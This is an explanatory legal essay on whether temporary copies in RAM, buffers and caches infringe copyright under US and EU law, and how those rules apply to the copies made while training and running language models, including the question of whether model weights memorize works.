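# Temporary copies in copyright law and liability for what AI models memorize

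## What counts as a copy, and where an AI model's life cycle makes copies

Copyright gives the author of a book, song or news article a set of exclusive rights. One is the reproduction right, which lets the author make copies or allow others to make them. For most of copyright's history, a copy was a physical object. But a computer must write data into its working memory (random-access memory, or RAM) before it can display a page or play a song. Often it also keeps pieces of the data in a buffer, which holds data in transit, or in a cache, which stores recently used data for quick reuse. These temporary copies may last milliseconds or weeks, and since the early 1990s courts and legislatures have had to decide whether making one requires the copyright owner's permission.

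Generative AI has reopened the question of what counts as a copy. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting likely next words. To train one, a developer passes enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright, through computer memory. The finished model can sometimes reproduce long passages of that text. Some copies made along the way last about a second and others last for years, so whether the old rules on buffers and caches cover a given copy depends on what it is and how long it lasts.

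### No copy, or an excused copy

Someone accused of copying can argue that the machine made no copy, or can admit the copy and argue that the law excuses it. How long the copy lasts affects both arguments, but in different ways.

In the United States, whether a temporary reproduction counts as a copy depends on fixation. The *Copyright Law of the United States* defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A work is fixed only if it remains there for "more than transitory duration", which Congress did not define in seconds. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of AI training, compares two appeals court rulings. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the court found a copy in software that stayed in RAM long enough for a technician to use it to diagnose faults.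 In *Cartoon Network* (2008), the court found no copy in a buffer that held each small piece of a television stream for at most 1.2 seconds.

By contrast, Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), usually called the InfoSoc Directive, covers reproduction whether "temporary or permanent", so even a one-second buffer falls within the reproduction right. Article 5(1) then exempts some copies. Under its current corrected wording, the copy must be temporary, transient or incidental, and an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose must be to enable either a lawful use of the work or an intermediary's transmission of it between third parties, and it must have no independent economic significance. The drafters had browsing and caching in mind, and the directive's preamble mentions both.

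The same buffer could therefore count as an excused copy in Munich but not count as a copy at all in New York. The difference matters a great deal to a developer, because an excuse comes with conditions, which typically concern matters such as what the buffer was for, whether the text came from a pirate site or how much money the process earned. If there is no copy, a court doesn't need to consider any of these. The distinction also affects who bears the burden of proof. In the United States, the copyright owner has to prove copying, but the defendant has to prove fair use, the defence under which a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

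A copy's short duration helps avoid liability only if the copy was temporary from the start. Deleting a stored copy later does not undo the copying. Some commenters told the Copyright Office that developers may discard their data after training, and the Office replied that this made no difference to whether the developers had infringed. A copy kept for a long time can still be excused, because fair use has no time limit.

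### One article's route through a language model

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its evidence included output from OpenAI's GPT-4 that matched, almost word for word, a Times investigation into the city's taxi medallions, the permits to run a yellow cab. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) prints the article and the output side by side. How OpenAI handled that article is a matter for the lawsuit, but an article like it usually goes through these steps.

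A crawler, a program that fetches web pages in bulk, downloads the page. The developer may run the crawler or use a collection that an outside organisation has crawled. The article then goes into a corpus, the store of text from which the developer will pick training data. Moving the article to another disk, converting it to another file format, or putting it in a filtered subset makes a further copy each time. Some dataset builders also repeat sources they value, so the final mix may contain the same article several times.

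Next, software cleans the text by removing "Read more" links and social media counters, and sometimes the author's or owner's name. The developer then converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. People can't read a tokenized article directly, but anyone with the dictionary that matches tokens to text can turn it back into words, except for what the cleaning removed. Under copyright law, a file can be a copy of a work even if the work isn't directly readable. A JPEG file, for example, stores a photograph as a list of coefficients.

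To train the model, the developer copies the tokens to fast storage, then into RAM, then into the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. The tokens arrive there in batches of many texts. Early models took in only short stretches of text (512 tokens for OpenAI's first GPT), but Meta trained Llama 3 on examples of roughly 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, long enough to hold an ordinary news article in full.

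What the batch acts on is the weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The U.S. Copyright Office explains them with a line from school algebra. The formula *ax* + *b* has a fixed shape, and choosing *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 settles what it does with any *x*. A language model is a far larger formula with billions of such numbers, which start out random. In each training step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the text, and the software compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. If *θ* stands for the weights and *t*₁, *t*₂, … *t*ₙ for the article's tokens, training tries to raise the sum

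log P*θ*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + log P*θ*(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂) + … + log P*θ*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

by nudging every weight slightly in the direction that increases it. The nudge combines the effect of all the texts in the batch. Once the next batch overwrites this one, what remains of the taxi article is a tiny shift in billions of numbers, mixed up with the shifts from everything that shared its batch.

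The information in such a shift depends on the training sentence. One official told the Times that nobody wanted to kill the golden goose. Training on that sentence makes "goose" slightly more likely after "golden", as training on thousands of other pages does. Training on the sentence that introduces him makes his job and his dates in office more likely after his name, which few other pages do. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the Office observes that nothing in the process seems to confine it to abstract patterns, even if those are what the developer wants.

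During training, the developer periodically saves the weights to disk. Each saved set, called a checkpoint, lets engineers resume after a crash, compare versions, or go back and train in another direction. The last set, usually after further training on smaller and more carefully chosen data, becomes the released model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights on servers and sell access. Apple puts a small model on its devices. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and Perplexity and Nvidia have trained Llama models further to make their own. By the spring of 2025, one version of Llama 3 was being downloaded more than six million times a month. If the weights contain any of the article, so does each downloaded copy.

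When someone uses the model, a server or laptop loads the weights into memory. The software converts the user's prompt into tokens, runs them through the weights, picks the next token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats. The answer appears on the user's screen, and often in a saved conversation and the provider's logs. Some systems also fetch documents while answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the taxi article is among them, the system makes a new copy of it that doesn't come from training.

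The durations marked "illustrative" in the table are rough guesses for a large model, because developers seldom publish such figures and their practices differ.

| Stage | What the computer holds | Form | Roughly how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | The article and the page around it | Web page in a buffer, then a file | Seconds in the buffer (illustrative) |
| Corpus | The article, perhaps several times over | Files on disk | Often years, for reuse in later projects |
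| Cleaning and tokenizing | The article without its page furniture | Text, then a sequence of numbers | Weeks to years (illustrative) |
| Loading for a training step | The article, or a long piece of it, in a batch | Tokens in RAM and GPU memory | A second to a few minutes (illustrative) |
| Weight update | Predictions, errors and adjustments for the whole batch | Numbers in GPU memory | Under a minute (illustrative) |
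| Checkpoint | The weights as they stand at that moment | Billions of numbers on disk | Days to years (illustrative) |
| Released weights | The final weights | The same, on servers or users' machines | Years (illustrative), unchanged unless someone trains them further |
| Loading for use | A working copy of the weights | Numbers in GPU memory | Minutes to weeks (illustrative) |
| Output | New text, occasionally the article's own words | Text on screen, in chat histories and logs | Seconds to produce, then days to years in storage (illustrative) |

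Judges have begun to consider these stages separately. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors whose books Anthropic had used, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) lists four main ways in which the company copied each book it chose for training. Anthropic made a working copy, a cleaned copy and a tokenized copy, which it copied repeatedly during training. It admitted that even estimating the total would be impractical. The fourth was a "compressed" copy inside the finished model, which the plaintiffs alleged. The judge assumed this copy existed without deciding whether it did, so the order is weak authority on what weights contain. He held that the training copies were fair use, as were the scans of books Anthropic had bought, although the company meant to keep its library "forever". He refused to excuse the pirated books in the same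 library.

Few people dispute that the early stages involve copying. Most of those who wrote to the Copyright Office about collecting and preparing data either agreed that it did or did not contest the point. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, which fiercely criticizes a German ruling against OpenAI, also accepts that developers make ordinary copies on disk and in RAM while gathering data, and mostly transient ones during training. It disputes that the weights are a copy. The Copyright Office agrees that the copies made in training are temporary, but adds that they may last long enough to infringe, depending on the hardware and software.

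The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court shows a similar division. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) gave the judges non-binding advice on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. He thought the questions about training were inadmissible, partly for lack of evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He answered them anyway, but warned that some of his views on such hypothetical points were provisional. He concluded that training involves acts of reproduction, and he treated the trained model separately from training and the steps before it.

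### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann define three terms needed in the dispute over weights, one of which is memorization. A model has memorized a particular training text if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text, even if nobody has done so. They compare this with Google Books, which permanently withholds one page in ten of a scanned book from search results but keeps those pages in its database. Likewise, a model could have memorized the taxi article even if a filter stopped every attempt to output it.

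Regurgitation is the output of memorized material, whether or not the user wanted it. For example, a student might ask a chatbot why the taxi market collapsed and get back four paragraphs of the Times's wording. Extraction is regurgitation that the user brings about on purpose. Researchers did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion by typing in the name "Ann Graham Lotz", which produced a grainy but unmistakable version of a photograph from its training data. The Times's complaint alleges that the right prompt produces its articles, but it doesn't specify whether the user was trying to get them.

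Much of the output that looks derivative does not reproduce memorized training data. An image generator asked for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford drew a recognisable Vader, but no such picture existed for it to memorize. The drawing may still raise copyright problems. A model can also regurgitate text that anyone may copy, such as an alphabetical list of the American states. How much protected text models memorize has to be measured. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is legally a copy of it, but the definitions of memorization and regurgitation apply whether or not a court agrees.

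Memorization makes it hard to sort the stages by duration alone. The batch containing the taxi article is gone within minutes, but if the training update leaves enough in the weights for someone to extract the article, that brief copy has led to something that lasts for years on every machine that downloads them. Which of these stages can the law on temporary copies cover?

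## RAM, buffers and caches in United States law

In the United States, a temporary reproduction counts as a copy only if the work is fixed. The Copyright Act's definition requires an embodiment "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work "for a period of more than transitory duration". A computer can display or copy whatever its memory chips hold, so most disputes about temporary copies concern the phrase about duration. That phrase may set a minimum time that every copy must last, or it may only describe how stable the embodiment must be. On the second reading, even a very brief copy counts if someone can use it.

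The Supreme Court has not chosen between these readings, so the federal appeals courts have had to. Each court's rulings bind only the trial courts in its own region, or circuit. The Ninth, Second and Fourth Circuits have all ruled on temporary copies, and they don't quite agree. The Ninth includes California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. The Second includes New York, where the Times sued, and the Fourth runs from Maryland to South Carolina.

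### Software in RAM

MAI Systems made computers and their operating systems, and Peak Computer repaired those computers. To find a fault, a Peak technician had to run MAI's operating system on the customer's computer, which meant loading it from disk into RAM. MAI sued, and in *MAI v. Peak* (1993) the Ninth Circuit held that loading the software made a copy. The court reasoned briefly that the version in RAM was stable enough to count as fixed because the technician could use it to read the system's error log and diagnose the problem. In *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), which concerned television buffers, the Second Circuit observed that the Ninth Circuit had quoted the statute's language on duration without analysing it.

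In 1994, in another dispute between MAI and independent repairers, a Virginia trial court ruled that a program in RAM can be fixed even though RAM loses its contents when the power goes off. The judge reasoned that someone could leave a computer running for months, or for its whole life, and that a program kept in RAM all that time is effectively permanent. He suggested that a program that stays in RAM for "minutes or longer" is fixed, but that one might not be if the user shuts the machine down "within seconds or fractions of a second" of loading it.

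Critics of *MAI* had a stronger argument in the Act's history. The House committee that reported on the bill in 1976 wrote that the definition would exclude images projected briefly on a screen and reproductions captured "momentarily" in a computer's memory. Some scholars took this to mean that Congress never intended RAM to count. The U.S. Copyright Office took it to exclude only what a computer holds for a moment. The Office's reading fits the word "momentarily" better, but the word doesn't set a limit in seconds. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor, mocked *MAI*'s logic by saying that it would make holding a mirror up to a book an infringement, since the reflection lasts as long as the person is willing to hold the mirror there. The Office replied that a mirror doesn't store the page, so there is no embodiment whose duration could be measured. That answers the mirror example but not the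 worry behind it, that because computers can't show a text without loading it, reading on a screen needs a permission or an excuse that reading on paper never did.

Since 1980, § 117(a) of the Act has let the owner of a copy of a computer program make another copy as an essential step in running it. Peak couldn't use that rule because MAI licensed its software instead of selling it, and the Ninth Circuit held that Peak's customers were not owners. A manufacturer could therefore shut out independent repairers by refusing them a licence.

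Congress closed that gap in 1998 with § 117(c), which lets the owner or lessee of a machine copy a program, or authorize a repairer to copy it, by switching the machine on for maintenance or repair. The machine must lawfully contain an authorized copy of the program. The repairer must use the new copy for nothing else and destroy it as soon as the work is finished. Programs that the machine doesn't need to start up may be copied when the power comes on, but the repairer may not otherwise use them.

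Congress thus reversed the outcome for repairers but left the definition of "fixed" unchanged, and the significance of that choice is debatable. Seltzer writes in *Content, Sharing, Copyright*, a law course page, that Congress overruled specific results of *MAI* but did not address whether RAM copies should count as copies. Marybeth Peters, then head of the Copyright Office, told a House subcommittee that some commenters had argued that such a narrow amendment reaffirmed the rule that RAM copies fall under the reproduction right (*Statement of Marybeth Peters*, 2001).

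Congress's silence is weak evidence that it approved of *MAI*. The older § 117(a) supports the decision better, because Congress would hardly have needed to permit the copy made by running a program if the law didn't regard it as a copy. But this shows only that some RAM copies count as copies under the law. Section 117 also covers only computer programs, so it doesn't protect a person who loads a novel or a news article into memory.

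### The Copyright Office's 2001 test

The 1998 legislation also required the Copyright Office to study several issues, including how the law should treat temporary copies. Internet radio stations wanted an exemption for the few moments of each song that listeners' software kept in a buffer to keep playback smooth. The stations already paid for the right to perform the music and feared having to pay again for the buffer copies. Others wanted an exemption for every copy incidental to a lawful use.

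In its August 2001 report, the Copyright Office argued that Congress meant the reproduction right to cover every reproduction from which someone can draw economic value. It reasoned that the value of a digital copy lies in the ability to perceive it, copy it or send it on. The Office therefore proposed a general rule that the right covers a reproduction unless it "manifests itself so fleetingly that it cannot be copied, perceived or communicated".

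Almost any data held in memory passes this test, because the test depends on what someone can do with the data and sets no minimum duration. The Copyright Office acknowledged this when it remarked that nobody would have a reason to build a memory that could store data but not give it back. If a processor reads a buffer every tenth of a second, the data was there long enough to be read, so the buffer holds a copy.

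The Office supported its view with the wording of the Act. A separate section lets broadcasters keep certain "ephemeral recordings" for up to six months. Such recordings would need no exemption unless they were fixed, so "transitory" must mean something shorter than "ephemeral". The Office also doubted that anyone could set a time limit or prove in court whether a copy had exceeded it. Its most practical argument concerned a new way of selling software, in which the program arrives over a network, runs once and disappears. The customer never owns a lasting copy, so the whole value of the sale lies in the temporary one. This argument is persuasive for a program that someone runs for an afternoon, but much less so for data that lasts a tenth of a second in transit.

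The Office had read the reproduction right broadly, so it relied on exceptions to limit the right's effect. It thought the radio stations had a strong case that their buffers were fair use, and it suspected that some copyright owners were trying to be paid twice for one performance. It asked Congress to exempt those buffers but opposed a blanket exemption. Peters told the subcommittee that the webcasters' side saw no value in a buffer apart from the performance it served, while their opponents expected buffers to become more valuable as people listened to streams instead of buying recordings.

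### Copies in transit

The Fourth Circuit considered temporary copies in RAM in a case about photographs of commercial property owned by CoStar. LoopNet ran a website where estate agents listed buildings, and some of them uploaded CoStar's photographs. Each upload went into the RAM of a LoopNet computer. An employee then checked that it showed commercial property and carried no obvious sign of someone else's copyright, and clicked "accept". By September 2001 CoStar had found more than 300 of its photographs on the site.

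In *CoStar Group v. LoopNet, Inc.* (2004), two of the three Fourth Circuit judges held that LoopNet was not a direct infringer, mainly because its subscribers had done the copying. As further support, they wrote that when a company runs a system purely to carry other people's data, the copies it makes along the way "would appear not to be 'fixed'". Such copies are automatic responses to users' requests, they reasoned, and the company has no more interest in the content than a telephone company has in the content of a call.

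The judges kept their ruling consistent with *MAI*. They reasoned that someone who downloads software to his own computer possesses it, and the software then runs for his benefit, so the copy is no longer transitory. They concluded that "transitory duration" is "both a qualitative and quantitative characterization", which covers how long the copy lasts and whether the data is still on its way to somebody else.

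Zimmerman (2005), in *CoStar Reopens Settled Fixation Issue in Online Digital Environment*, called the passage a little-noticed alternative holding that undermined an unbroken line of cases treating RAM copies as fixed. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2008) also saw it as indirectly disagreeing with *MAI*, although the judges had denied any conflict.

The passage is hard to reconcile with the facts. LoopNet's pictures stayed on a public website long enough for a competitor to find hundreds of them, which is not "transitory" in any ordinary sense. Only the second half of the formula, whose business the data serves, could lead to the court's answer, and it makes the question of whether a copy exists nearly the same as the question of who is responsible for it. Because the judges worded the passage tentatively and could have decided the case on responsibility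 alone, the passage gives network operators useful support but gives others little.

The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *CoStar*, considered RAM again in *Quantum Systems v. Sprint Nextel* (2009), an unpublished and therefore non-binding decision. The software loaded into RAM whenever the computers started and stayed there while they ran. The court held that the copies in RAM were fixed, applying the part of *CoStar* that had left *MAI* undisturbed to a company using software on its own machines.

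### Cablevision's buffers

*Cartoon Network* is usually called *Cablevision*, after the defendant, a cable television company. In 2006 Cablevision announced a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on the company's own hard disks instead of in a box under the television. To run it, Cablevision split the stream of programmes that it was already sending to homes. One copy went to viewers as before. The other went into a buffer that held at most 1.2 seconds of programming while the system reformatted it, and then into a second buffer that held at most 0.1 seconds of each channel. There, a server checked whether any customer had asked to record the programme and, if so, sent the data on towards that customer's share of a disk. New data overwrote the old in the second buffer every tenth of a second, whether or not anyone had asked for a recording.

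Television and film companies sued Cablevision before the service opened. The plaintiffs agreed to argue only direct infringement, and in return Cablevision gave up fair use. The buffers ran whether or not anybody pressed "record", so Cablevision couldn't argue that its customers were responsible for them. Its liability for the buffers therefore depended on whether they held copies, which made the case unusually well suited to produce a ruling on what a copy is.

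The trial judge decided that the buffered data were copies, because the system could reproduce the programmes from the buffers. The Second Circuit held that he had considered only one of two requirements. It read the Act as imposing an "embodiment requirement", that the work be in a medium from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, and a "duration requirement", that it stay there for more than a transitory period. Data must meet both to count as a copy.

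The judges readily found that the buffers embodied the works, because Cablevision's own system read usable data from them. They said the answer might differ if only a single second of a much longer work ever entered a buffer, since that might be a minuscule part of the work rather than the work itself, but every second of every programme passed through Cablevision's buffers.

Cablevision won on duration because no piece of data lasted more than 1.2 seconds, and the system automatically overwrote each piece as soon as it had processed it. In *MAI*, by contrast, the software stayed in RAM until somebody turned the computer off. The plaintiffs' only reply was that the data lasted long enough for Cablevision to copy from it. The judges answered that this would make the duration words pointless, since anything a machine can copy from would then satisfy both requirements. They rejected the Copyright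 Office's 2001 test for the same reason. Courts follow that kind of agency opinion only so far as it persuades them, and the Office had not explained why Congress would have included the duration words if they had no effect.

The trial judge had followed *MAI*, but the Second Circuit read that case narrowly. Nobody in *MAI* seems to have disputed how long the software stayed in RAM, and the Second Circuit judges thought it fair to assume that it was at least several minutes. On that reading, *MAI* establishes that loading a program into RAM can make a copy, but leaves open whether it always does. This is a convincing account of what the Ninth Circuit decided, because a court doesn't settle a point that nobody raised.

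The weaker part of the opinion is its inconsistent treatment of the buffer's contents. To decide whether the buffer embodied a programme, the judges added together all the programme's seconds, but to decide how long the embodiment lasted, they timed each piece separately. A 1.2-second buffer never holds more than 1/1,500 of a half-hour programme, but it holds some part of the programme for the entire half hour. The Copyright Office had warned in 2001 that small buffer copies could add up to a whole work, and the trial judge had made a similar point. The judges did not explain why they added the pieces together for one question but not the other. One available reason is that a person who got hold of the buffer at any moment would get only 1.2 seconds of television.

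The holding is also narrower than it is often taken to be. The judges called the inquiry "necessarily fact-specific", said that other factors could change the result, and noted that they had heard no compelling argument on the other side. They ruled on a 1.2-second buffer that was overwritten automatically, and did not decide how to treat a buffer that lasts ten seconds or a minute, or one that keeps its contents until a person clears it. The recordings on the hard disks were a separate issue, which Cablevision won because the court held that its customers made them.

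### Caches and the safe harbours

A search engine's cache often keeps pages for days or weeks, so the argument that such a copy is transitory has almost no chance of succeeding. In the leading American cases on caches, the defendants won on other grounds.

Google's crawler stored the code of every web page it visited, and a "Cached" link in Google's search results showed the stored version. Over three days in January 2004, Blake Field, a lawyer and writer in Nevada, wrote 51 works, which he soon published on a free website. He allowed all crawlers to visit the site and deliberately left out the standard "no-archive" tag, which would have prevented the link. He then sued Google for $2.55 million. In *Field v. Google, Inc.* (2006), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada found that Field had decided to manufacture a claim.

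Google won on every ground it raised. The judge held that the user who clicked the link, not Google, made the copy the user received. He also held that Field had impliedly licensed the copying, that Field's own conduct barred him from complaining of it, and that it was fair use. Stanford CIS (2006) reports that the purpose of the use and its effect on the market weighed strongly for Google. The judge did not rule for Google on the ground that a cached page is not a copy. He also did not have to consider the crawler's initial copies, because Field never complained about them.

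The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reached a similar position the following year in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007). Perfect 10, which sold photographs of models, had objected to Google's image search. Citing *MAI*, the court held that an image stored on a server, hard disk or other storage device is a copy. Google's thumbnails were therefore copies, but the court found them probably fair use because a search engine uses a picture for a different purpose from the photographer's. The court found no copies of the photographs in Google's web cache, but only because the cache stored the text of web pages and not the pictures. That text included the address from which a browser could fetch each picture.

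Perfect 10 also pointed to the copies that users' browsers automatically keep of the images they display. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether those copies would otherwise infringe, because it held that they were fair use. The browser kept no more than it needed, and the effect on the market was slight. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Search Engines*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes both the *Field* and *Perfect 10* decisions as findings that the search engines did not infringe. This is correct about the outcomes but can mislead readers about the reasons, which matter because a defendant who wins on fair use has to win again whenever the facts change.

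Congress had added another defence in 1998, in § 512 of the Act. Its "safe harbours" protect online service providers from damages and leave copyright owners only limited court orders against them. Section 512(a) covers a company that carries data between other people. Someone else must start the transmission, and an automatic process must handle it. The company may not choose the material, pick the recipients or alter the content, and it may not keep a copy ordinarily accessible to the recipients for longer than the transmission reasonably requires.

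Section 512(b) covers caching, in which a provider automatically stores another person's web page when one user requests it, so that later users can get it quickly. The provider must leave the page unaltered, follow the publisher's instructions on refreshing it and respect any password or payment barrier. If the publisher or a court has had the original taken down, the provider must remove the cached page promptly after receiving proper notice.

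Field argued that Google's storage was not "intermediate and temporary", as § 512(b) requires, that he had not transmitted his pages to anyone at the recipient's request, and that Google did not meet some of the other conditions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada rejected these arguments. Google kept pages for roughly 14 to 20 days, which the judge considered temporary. He relied on a 2004 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that an internet provider's storage of newsgroup messages for 14 days was "transient" under § 512(a).

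"Transient" and "transitory" mean different things in different parts of the Copyright Act. A copy kept for fourteen days is "transient" under the § 512 safe harbour, so the provider need not pay damages for it. But a copy that lasts a few minutes is more than "transitory" under the definition of "fixed".

The safe harbours in § 512 don't settle which temporary copies count, because under § 512(l) a provider that falls outside them can still argue that it never infringed. Someone could infer from the safe harbours that Congress thought these copies infringed. CoStar made a version of this argument against LoopNet, claiming that § 512 had replaced the earlier case law protecting passive providers. The Fourth Circuit rejected it based on the plain language of the Act.

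### One file, held for a second, an hour and a month

A court deciding today whether a temporary copy counts would first consider embodiment, which requires that enough of the work sit in memory for a person or a machine to perceive or reproduce it. It would then consider duration, where the test depends on the circuit. A New York judge must ask how long each piece of data stays and whether the system overwrites it automatically. A Virginia judge would also ask whether the data is in transit for somebody else or already serving the computer's owner. *MAI* binds a California judge, but the Second Circuit reads it as leaving very short periods undecided. None of these decisions sets a threshold in seconds, so the law is unsettled between 1.2 seconds, which was too short, and the several minutes that the Second Circuit assumed in *MAI*.

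Suppose a company has a text file of one complete news article but no licence for the article. It could load the file into a buffer that overwrites itself after a second, keep it in RAM for an hour, or store it on disk for a month.

| How long the company holds the file | Second Circuit | Fourth Circuit | Ninth Circuit | Copyright Office's 2001 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second, then automatic overwriting | Probably no copy | No copy if the file is in transit for someone else; otherwise uncertain | Undecided | Copy |
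| One hour in RAM | Copy | Copy if the company uses it for itself | Copy | Copy |
| One month on disk | Copy | Copy if the company uses it for itself | Copy | Copy |

The one-second buffer resembles Cablevision's, except that Cablevision's never held more than a small part of a programme, while this one holds the whole article at once because a text file is so small. Embodiment is therefore beyond dispute, and the publisher could argue that holding a complete article, even for a second, is one of the "other factors" that the Second Circuit left open. But duration is a separate requirement, and one second is shorter than the 1.2 seconds in Cablevision. The company probably wins in New York without having to explain why it wanted the article.

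A company that holds a copyrighted article in RAM for an hour needs a legal justification for that copy. If the file were a program and the company owned a copy of it, § 117(a) would let the company load it in order to run it. For an article, the company has to show fair use or an implied licence, such as the one a publisher gives readers by putting a page on the open web.

Keeping the article on disk for a month raises the same defences, and possibly the § 512(b) safe harbour. If the company is caching the publisher's page for its users and meets the section's conditions, it should owe no damages, though the publisher would stress that a month is longer than the 14 to 20 days in *Field*. If the company keeps the article for its own purposes, the safe harbour doesn't apply, and without a licence it can rely only on fair use.

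## The European Union's exception for temporary copies, and the United Kingdom's version

The InfoSoc Directive's reproduction right covers temporary and partial copies, so European judges spend much less time than American ones on whether a brief copy exists. They focus instead on whether Article 5(1), the exception for temporary copies, excuses it. According to *CJEU says that you can keep browsing the internet* (2014), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, this is the directive's only mandatory exception. The exception's wording is abstract, and most of its practical meaning comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

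### How small a copy can be

Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company, sent its customers summaries of newspaper articles on subjects they had chosen. To find the articles, its employees scanned newspaper pages into image files. Software converted each image into text and deleted the image. It then searched the text for the customer's keyword, saved that word with the five words on either side, and deleted the text. Finally, it printed a cover sheet showing each eleven-word extract and how far into the article it appeared.

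The Danish newspaper publishers' association objected, and the dispute went to the CJEU twice. In its first ruling, *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the court held that eleven words can be a reproduction "in part". It reasoned that copyright doesn't protect single words, but that an author shows originality by choosing, ordering and combining them, and that part of a sentence may be enough to convey that originality. It added that a customer with several keywords might receive enough extracts from one article to piece together long passages. It left the Danish courts to decide whether Infopaq's extracts were original enough. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Infopaq-case finally decided after eight years*, the Danish Supreme Court eventually held that eleven words can qualify and that Infopaq needed the publishers' consent.

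The CJEU applied the same test to equipment that holds only a small part of a work at a time. Karen Murphy showed English Premier League football in her pub using a Greek satellite decoder, which cost her less than a British subscription. The decoder stored pieces of the broadcast in its memory and sent them to the television screen. In *Premier League* (2011), often called *QC Leisure* after another party, the court held that the reproduction right covers even such transient fragments if they express the author's own intellectual creation. It told national courts to examine together the fragments that exist at the same moment.

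In *Cablevision*, by contrast, the Second Circuit added up every second that passed through the buffer and found that the buffer embodied a whole programme. The European method seems to favour the equipment's owner, since the fragments present at a single moment may be too slight to count, but it has no duration test. If 1.2 seconds of a film are original enough, Cablevision's buffer would have held a copy under European law, and the company would have needed a legal justification for it.

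### What the exception requires

The CJEU divides Article 5(1) into five conditions:

1. The copy is temporary.
2. It is either transient or incidental.
3. A technological process needs it as an integral and essential part.
4. It serves only to let an intermediary carry a work between other people over a network, or to make a lawful use of the work possible.
5. It has no economic significance of its own.

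In *Infopaq* the CJEU held that a copy must meet every condition of the exception, and that courts must read each condition strictly because the exception departs from the general rule that copying needs permission. In *QC Leisure* it added that the exception must still allow new technologies to develop and must balance the interests of copyright owners and users. Courts now cite both, and the outcome depends a good deal on which one they stress.

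### Temporary copies and a platform's servers

The word "temporary" received little attention until a dispute about YouTube, SoundCloud and similar platforms. When a user uploads a video, the platform's servers automatically store a copy so that others can watch it. In Austria, the collecting society Austro-Mechana manages reproduction rights, among others, and the collecting society AKM manages the right to communicate works to the public. Their case against the Austrian regulator of collecting societies raised the question whether a platform with permission to show a work also needs permission for the copy on its server.

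On 26 March 2026, Advocate General Emiliou advised the CJEU, in a non-binding opinion in *Austro-Mechana*, that server copies are reproductions and that Article 5(1) does not excuse them. IE-Forum's *Technisch noodzakelijke serverkopieën bij platforms zijn reproducties* (2026) explains that this is because a platform may store them for a long time. Rosati (2026), in *AG Emiliou advises CJEU to rule that OCSSPs' authorization under Article 17*, quotes his remark that it is "in principle, irrelevant" that the copies are merely incidental to showing the work. The facts resemble those of *CoStar*, in which the Fourth Circuit suggested that a company carrying other people's uploads makes no fixed copies. The Advocate General's view is easier to reconcile with a file that stays on a website for months.

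He nevertheless thought that platforms should need only one licence. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires them to obtain permission to communicate users' uploads to the public. He argued that this permission would be useless if copyright owners could still sue over the copies made automatically with every upload, and that owners can include the value of those copies in the price of the licence. This reasoning depends on the special rules for content-sharing platforms, so it does not help a company that stores works for some other purpose.

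Rosati thinks the court should follow the opinion, and that the point about incidental copies is also useful in the debate over what AI models memorize. *Digital reproductions under the microscope in Europe* (Preiss, 2026) described the case as still pending before the CJEU on 1 April 2026. A later IPKat post, on the court's May ruling about Meta and press publishers, mentioned the case but still referred only to the Advocate General. Until the judges rule, the opinion has only persuasive value.

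### Automatic deletion

Under the 2009 *Infopaq* ruling, a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the technological process needs and the process deletes it automatically. The CJEU did not want an author's protection to depend on whether a person remembers or chooses to delete the copy. It accepted that Infopaq's image and text files might be transient if the computer deleted them without human help, and it told the Danish court to check whether the same was true of the saved extracts.

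The printed cover sheets did not qualify for the exception, because paper lasts until a person throws it away and nothing in Infopaq's process destroyed it. Infopaq therefore needed the publishers' consent to run the process as a whole.

This test sets no fixed time limit. A web page that stays on a screen all afternoon can be transient, because the browser removes it when the reader moves on. A file that a technician deletes by hand after ten seconds probably isn't transient, since the technician could have kept it. An American court following *Cablevision* might well decide both cases the other way.

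A copy that isn't transient can still qualify for the exception if it is incidental. According to The IPKat, the CJEU ruled in a 2014 case about web browsing that a copy is incidental if it has neither an existence nor a purpose independent of the technological process. An incidental copy can therefore outlast the task that produced it, but it must still be temporary.

### An integral and essential part of the process

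After the 2009 ruling, the Danish Supreme Court was unsure whether Infopaq could lawfully do everything except print, so it sent the case back to the CJEU. In *Infopaq v DDF* (2012), the CJEU held that a copy is an integral and essential part of a technological process if it is made entirely within that process and the process could not work "correctly and efficiently" without it. An employee can start the process by putting pages into a scanner; only deletion has to happen without human intervention.

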